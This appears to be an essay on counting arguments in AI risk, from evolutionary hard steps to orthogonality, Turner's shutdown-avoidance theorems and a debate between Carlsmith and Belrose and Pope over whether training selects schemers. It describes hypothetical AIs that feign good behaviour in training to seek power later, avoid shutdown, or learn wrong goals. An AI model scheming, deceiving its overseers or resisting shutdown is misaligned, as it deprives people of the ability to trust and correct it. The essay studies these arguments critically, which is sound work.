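The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Evolution took about four billion years to produce us, and the Earth will be habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion in total. We have no obvious reason to expect the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the habitable lifetime of a planet, and it could easily be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. So it is probably longer, and most planets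 stop being habitable before intelligence evolves.

Carter's model assumes that evolution had to pass through several hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to trying to pick five locks in an hour, when the average times needed are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In the few that succeed, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, because anyone who took much longer on one of them ran out of time. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in the successful attempts.

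The time left over therefore gives a clue to the number of hard steps, though not to how hard each one was. In this model, the probability of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. If 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, evolution needed 80% of the time available. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share on which it appears at least this early is

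0.8^n

This probability is 21% with seven hard steps, about 1% with 20, and about two in ten billion with 100, so there were probably only a few hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that, under the model, very likely at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would make intelligence almost impossible to evolve.

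In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps. Biologists usually identify candidates by looking for changes that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Mills and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving, or that the first organisms to make a change may have prevented others from making it. They also argue that humans arrived late because the Earth couldn't support them sooner. For example, animals like us need plenty of oxygen, which took billions of years to build up in the atmosphere.

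If the alternative to hard steps that Mills and colleagues offer is correct, our late arrival is no longer good evidence that intelligence is rare. But a change that happened once because it was very unlikely can leave the same traces as one that happened once because the first success prevented later ones. Deciding between the two explanations will take more evidence from geology and biology.

### From evolution to engineering

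However much luck evolution needed, it didn't find intelligence by trying genomes at random. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A genome as long as ours has about 10^(1.8 × 10^9) possible sequences, so evolution tried almost none of them.

Engineers couldn't simply repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any one time. Simulating a neuron takes between about one and 10^10 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Running a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between 10^34 and 10^44 operations per second. (They give 10^31 as the lower figure, but their inputs imply 10^34.) The fastest computer when they wrote could perform 10^16.

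A better-designed search would need less computation than simulating evolution. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

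A problem that is easy for one kind of search can be very hard for another. No animal has evolved a radio, but engineers built one within about ten years of first producing radio waves, and yet no engineer can build a housefly. Engineers who want to make an intelligent machine can study brains and train programs on human writing, neither of which was available to evolution. They may therefore be able to follow a path that evolution never could, however small f is. But they still need partial successes that lead towards better ones, and a large N × f doesn't guarantee that any exist.

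## What the argument contributes to the case for AI risk

The case for catastrophic risk from AI requires that intelligent machines are possible, that some of them are more capable than people, that someone builds these, and that they have harmful aims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Carlsmith's fuller version, which has six premises about the period up to 2070. In it, a "misaligned" system is one with goals or behaviour that people don't want. The table adds the rough probability that Carlsmith gave each premise in his 2022 report, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

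| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
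| This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The combinatorial argument bears only on the part of the first premise that says such systems are possible. It doesn't address their cost or when they could be built. Even if it made the first premise certain, the product would rise only to about 8%. Its main use is to answer the objection that only brains can be intelligent, which, if true, would bring the product close to zero.

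People also use counting arguments to support two other parts of the case for AI risk: that machines could far surpass humans, and that the machines' goals would probably be harmful.

### Room above human intelligence

Brains have physical limits that machines can avoid. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

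A brain must also fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Machines are easier to copy than brains. A human expert takes about 25 years to raise and educate. If an emulation of her brain took up 12.5 petabytes, a 100-gigabyte-per-second connection could copy it in about 35 hours.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson adds that evolution had to produce a head narrow enough for the birth canal and a body that could move around. It also did not select for skill at algebraic number theory, which had no survival value. He sees no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of what physics allows.

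None of these differences is a direct measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A machine with more parts might likewise be no better at solving problems. Speed and copying, however, are advantages even without a better design. An emulation that ran 1,000 times as fast as the original scientist would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and engineers could run many copies at once.

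The psychologist Steven Pinker, who debated Aaronson in 2022, doubts that "superintelligence" is a useful concept. He compares it to "superpowers". Anyone can imagine a hero who flies, sees through walls and lifts cars, but no single kind of body would produce all these abilities. Machines can fly and detect X-rays, but each ability depends on a different technology.

Pinker also objects to extrapolating from IQ. He likens the general factor that psychologists extract from people's test scores to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have good sound systems too, but nobody could design a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher rating.

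Aaronson replies that we could recognise a superintelligence if we met one. It might exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Aaronson also imagines a 19th-century sceptic who thinks it absurd that one device could play music, order food and do difficult calculations, all of which computers now do.

The case for AI risk doesn't depend on a single score for intelligence, which Pinker is right to consider a poor guide to what machines could do. A machine that was better than anyone at science, planning, persuasion and programming would have a large advantage even if the four skills came from unrelated mechanisms. Pinker's warning that each skill may take decades of engineering is mostly a reason to expect such a machine later.

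The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a machine could think faster or remember more than people do, but could not be a higher kind of mind. He thinks that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could understand if they have enough time and memory, and that technology can give them more of both.

Nobody has proved this, but the case for risk may not depend on it, because speed matters in a conflict. Being able to devise a plan in a century helps people little if a machine can devise it in a day.

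In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram also sees limits on what a larger brain could do. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that systems above a low threshold generally perform equally sophisticated computations. He also argues that many processes are irreducible, meaning that even a larger brain would generally have to work through every step to find out what they will do.

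But Wolfram thinks that every irreducible system contains some patterns that allow shortcuts, and that brains work by exploiting them. A larger brain might hold more of these patterns in mind at once. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can already contain millions of concept-like patterns, most of which have no name. People can also keep only about five to seven items in working memory, which limits how deeply nested a sentence they can follow. On this account, a mind could be far more intelligent than a human's but still couldn't predict everything.

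The number of possible intelligent configurations of matter adds little to either side of the debate about AI risk. If the laws of physics limit intelligence to just above the human level, no configuration will exceed that limit, however many there are.

Suppose instead that ability follows a bell curve with no upper limit. The best of 10^40 independent draws would then be about 13 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10^80 about 19. The number of draws matters here only because we assumed that ability has no upper limit. The physical evidence that matter can be more intelligent than brains doesn't depend on that number.

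### From possible goals to probable ones

A vast space of minds could contain minds with almost any goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible, but people often go on to draw a conclusion about what is likely:

1. There are an enormous number of possible goals.
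2. Only a tiny fraction of them would leave humanity alive and well.
3. So an AI's goals will probably be outside that fraction.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* collects examples of counting arguments from Yudkowsky and his colleagues. In one, a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing we consider worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to hit on our preferences by accident. In another, a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

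Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two. There are about 11.9 million strings of five letters, and if 10,000 of them are English words, the fraction is less than one in a thousand. Yet nearly every string of five letters between two spaces in a newspaper is a word, because journalists don't choose letters at random. In the same way, the probability that an AI has an acceptable goal is

P(acceptable) = Σ p(g), summed over every acceptable goal g

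where p(g) is the probability that training produces goal g. This equals the fraction of goals that are acceptable only if p(g) is the same for every goal. The choice of weights makes no difference to whether a mind exists, but it makes all the difference here.

Goals that differ from ours also needn't be harmful. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which makes it misaligned but not a threat. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs AIs that value people so little, or something else so much, that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

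Someone who doesn't know p(g) might fall back on the principle of indifference and give every goal the same probability. The principle works well for a shuffled pack of cards, but in 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how it can fail. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a straight line drawn at random from one point on the circle to another, and asked how likely the line was to be longer than a side of the triangle.

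| How to draw a random line | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two points on the circle and join them | The second point is on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius | The point is on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the line that has it as its midpoint | The point is within half a radius of the centre, an area one quarter of the whole | 1/4 |

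Each method treats its possibilities as equally likely, but the methods divide up the possibilities differently. Jaynes argued that 1/2 is correct if someone throws long straws at the circle from far away. He could choose between the answers because he had described how the lines were produced. To do the same for an AI's goals, we would have to describe how training produces them.

Thorstad finds a similar problem in theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down permanently or settle in one of four other states. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them, and the other 80% favour staying on.

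Thorstad then replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, one of them gets the highest reward in about 96% (100/104) of the assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever.

A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it no longer relies on counting states, because the prediction now depends on what the agent values. Turner has since turned against arguments of this kind, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he describes the counting arguments in two of his own papers as irrelevant.

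### Counting schemers

The most closely debated counting argument about goals concerns *scheming*. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term for an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer must know it is in training and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It could get a high reward because it wants gold coins, because it wants the reward itself, or because it wants something that nearly always goes with gold coins. These goals are quite specific. A schemer could get the same reward while wanting to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all of future time, because each of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until it had more power. In this sense, more possible schemers than possible non-schemers get a high reward.

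Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument" that, other things being equal, training will select a schemer. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, on which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled. His gut estimate was a probability of about 25% for scheming if developers use methods like those of 2023 to train AIs that are capable of it.

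Carlsmith explains his caution about the strict version with an example about restaurants. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, there is a 91% chance he ate Chinese food. If every cuisine is equally likely, the chance is 33%. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants has some relevance, but Bob may just prefer Mexican food.

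Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network that generalises must answer new questions correctly, while one that overfits, or merely memorises its training examples, can give any answers to them. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that overfit, but trained networks usually generalise.

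Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers:

- There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums.
- There are therefore 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign an answer to every problem.
- The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all of these right.

They report that the fraction of these assignments that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for standard software to compute. A rough estimate is 10^(−185,000,000). If training picked one of these assignments at random, it would almost never find a network that could add. Yet the real network did well on problems it hadn't seen.

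Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can overfit this badly. Goldstein's team poisoned networks, much as Scherlis and Belrose later did, and found some that were nearly perfect on their training data but little better than a coin toss on new data. Many of these were close, in parameter space, to the network that ordinary training produced, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

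Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid and that the probability of AIs spontaneously becoming schemers is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody is a convincing answer to the strict counting argument, but refuting one argument for expecting scheming doesn't justify so low a figure.

In his response, Carlsmith extended the example of Bob. Suppose that the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and you learn that Bob spent his free time last week playing golf. If you had guessed from the number of venues, you would have wrongly picked the cinema, but this tells you very little about where Bob eats. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it may not count as a failure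 to generalise in the relevant sense. Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favours could make schemers seem quite unlikely, and he would rather discuss that evidence.

This is a good reply to the parody, but the example makes counting look more reliable than it is. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many residents eat Chinese food, so the number is evidence about Bob's tastes. Paperclips, staples and happiness are on the list of possible goals only because someone can imagine wanting them, so the length of that list isn't evidence about what training tends to produce.

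Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. Goals might qualify if an AI had a slot for its goal and separate machinery that pursued whatever was in the slot. Belrose and Pope think that an AI instead learns a collection of habits, and that its "goal" is a description people give of the resulting behaviour. Similarly, when a frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots, they think there is no exact fact about which of the two it wants. Carlsmith answers that people do act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there, and that an AI capable of scheming would presumably plan in a similar way.

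A better count would cover settings of a network's parameters, as the volume hypothesis does, instead of the functions the network could compute. Simpler functions tend to correspond to more settings. According to Turner, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger says his own counting arguments were always about parameter settings or a related mathematical measure of simplicity. Turner replies that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make the argument. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for one small model could be too low by millions of powers of ten. Counting schemers would require comparing two such volumes and telling which networks are schemers.

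The link with simplicity suggests another argument for scheming. Since a schemer can have almost any goal, it can have a very simple one, and training may favour simple solutions. Carlsmith doubts this matters much. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up only a millionth of the model. And a schemer has to understand what its developers want anyway, in order to pretend to want it.

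Experiments show that training can produce the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the usual place. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post adds that the problem went away when the researchers randomised the coin's position in just a couple of percent of training episodes. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training data, but the AI didn't learn any of them.

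This suggests that an AI's goal depends on its training data and on the *inductive biases* of the training method, and that the number of possible goals is a poor guide to which one it will have. These biases may or may not favour good goals. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training could settle on a simple but dangerous solution even when aligned behaviour is the single best solution on the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers how AIs could acquire undesirable long-term goals, and rates this as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the biases and on how people use the system.

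Thorstad is more optimistic because language models understand human morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is good evidence that such models don't interpret instructions as crudely as simple game-playing agents do. It is much weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer would give the same answer.

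### The comparison with creationism

Gyges argues that people who infer doom from the size of mind space treat AI development as a blind search. Creationists make the same mistake about evolution, as Gelernter did with proteins. Drawing a mind blindly would be like running a large neural network without training it, which produces only noise. Developers instead start from human writing and existing models, make changes and study the results.

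It is a mistake to infer a probability directly from the number of possible minds. Carlsmith's argument is harder to dismiss, because it concerns only AIs that do well in training. If a schemer and an honest AI behave identically in training, they get identical rewards, so the rewards can't be used to select the honest one, even if the schemer does harm later.

So guided search better explains why training produces capable AIs than why their goals would be good. Gyges's point about human data may help explain the goals, since an AI that learns from human writing should be far more like us than a random mind. But people have written about cruelty as well as kindness, and Gyges accepts that an incautious developer could still cause a disaster.

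Defenders of the mind-space argument can say that it was only meant to refute claims about all minds, as Yudkowsky's 2008 version does. Some people have suggested, for example, that any superintelligence would adopt the values we would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that philosophers dispute this, and that an AI might recognise such values without acting on them. The possibility of such an AI would be enough to refute the claim, even if nobody was likely to build one.

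Gyges calls this defence a "motte and bailey", retreating to a modest claim under criticism and returning to a bold one afterwards. "Vanishingly unlikely" does claim more than possibility, but people who make both claims may have separate reasons for the bold one. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that an AI may not want what its developers trained it to want, because there are many ways to perform well in training. That is a claim about what training can distinguish, and evidence about inductive biases can support or undermine it.

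One generally intelligent machine would prove that something other than a brain can be intelligent, but the number of possibilities, however large, doesn't determine a probability. Suppose that 10^100 possible goals are harmful and only one is harmless. If training always leads to the harmless one, the probability of a harmful goal is zero. Likewise, a single harmful goal among 10^100 harmless ones has a probability of 100% if training always leads to it.
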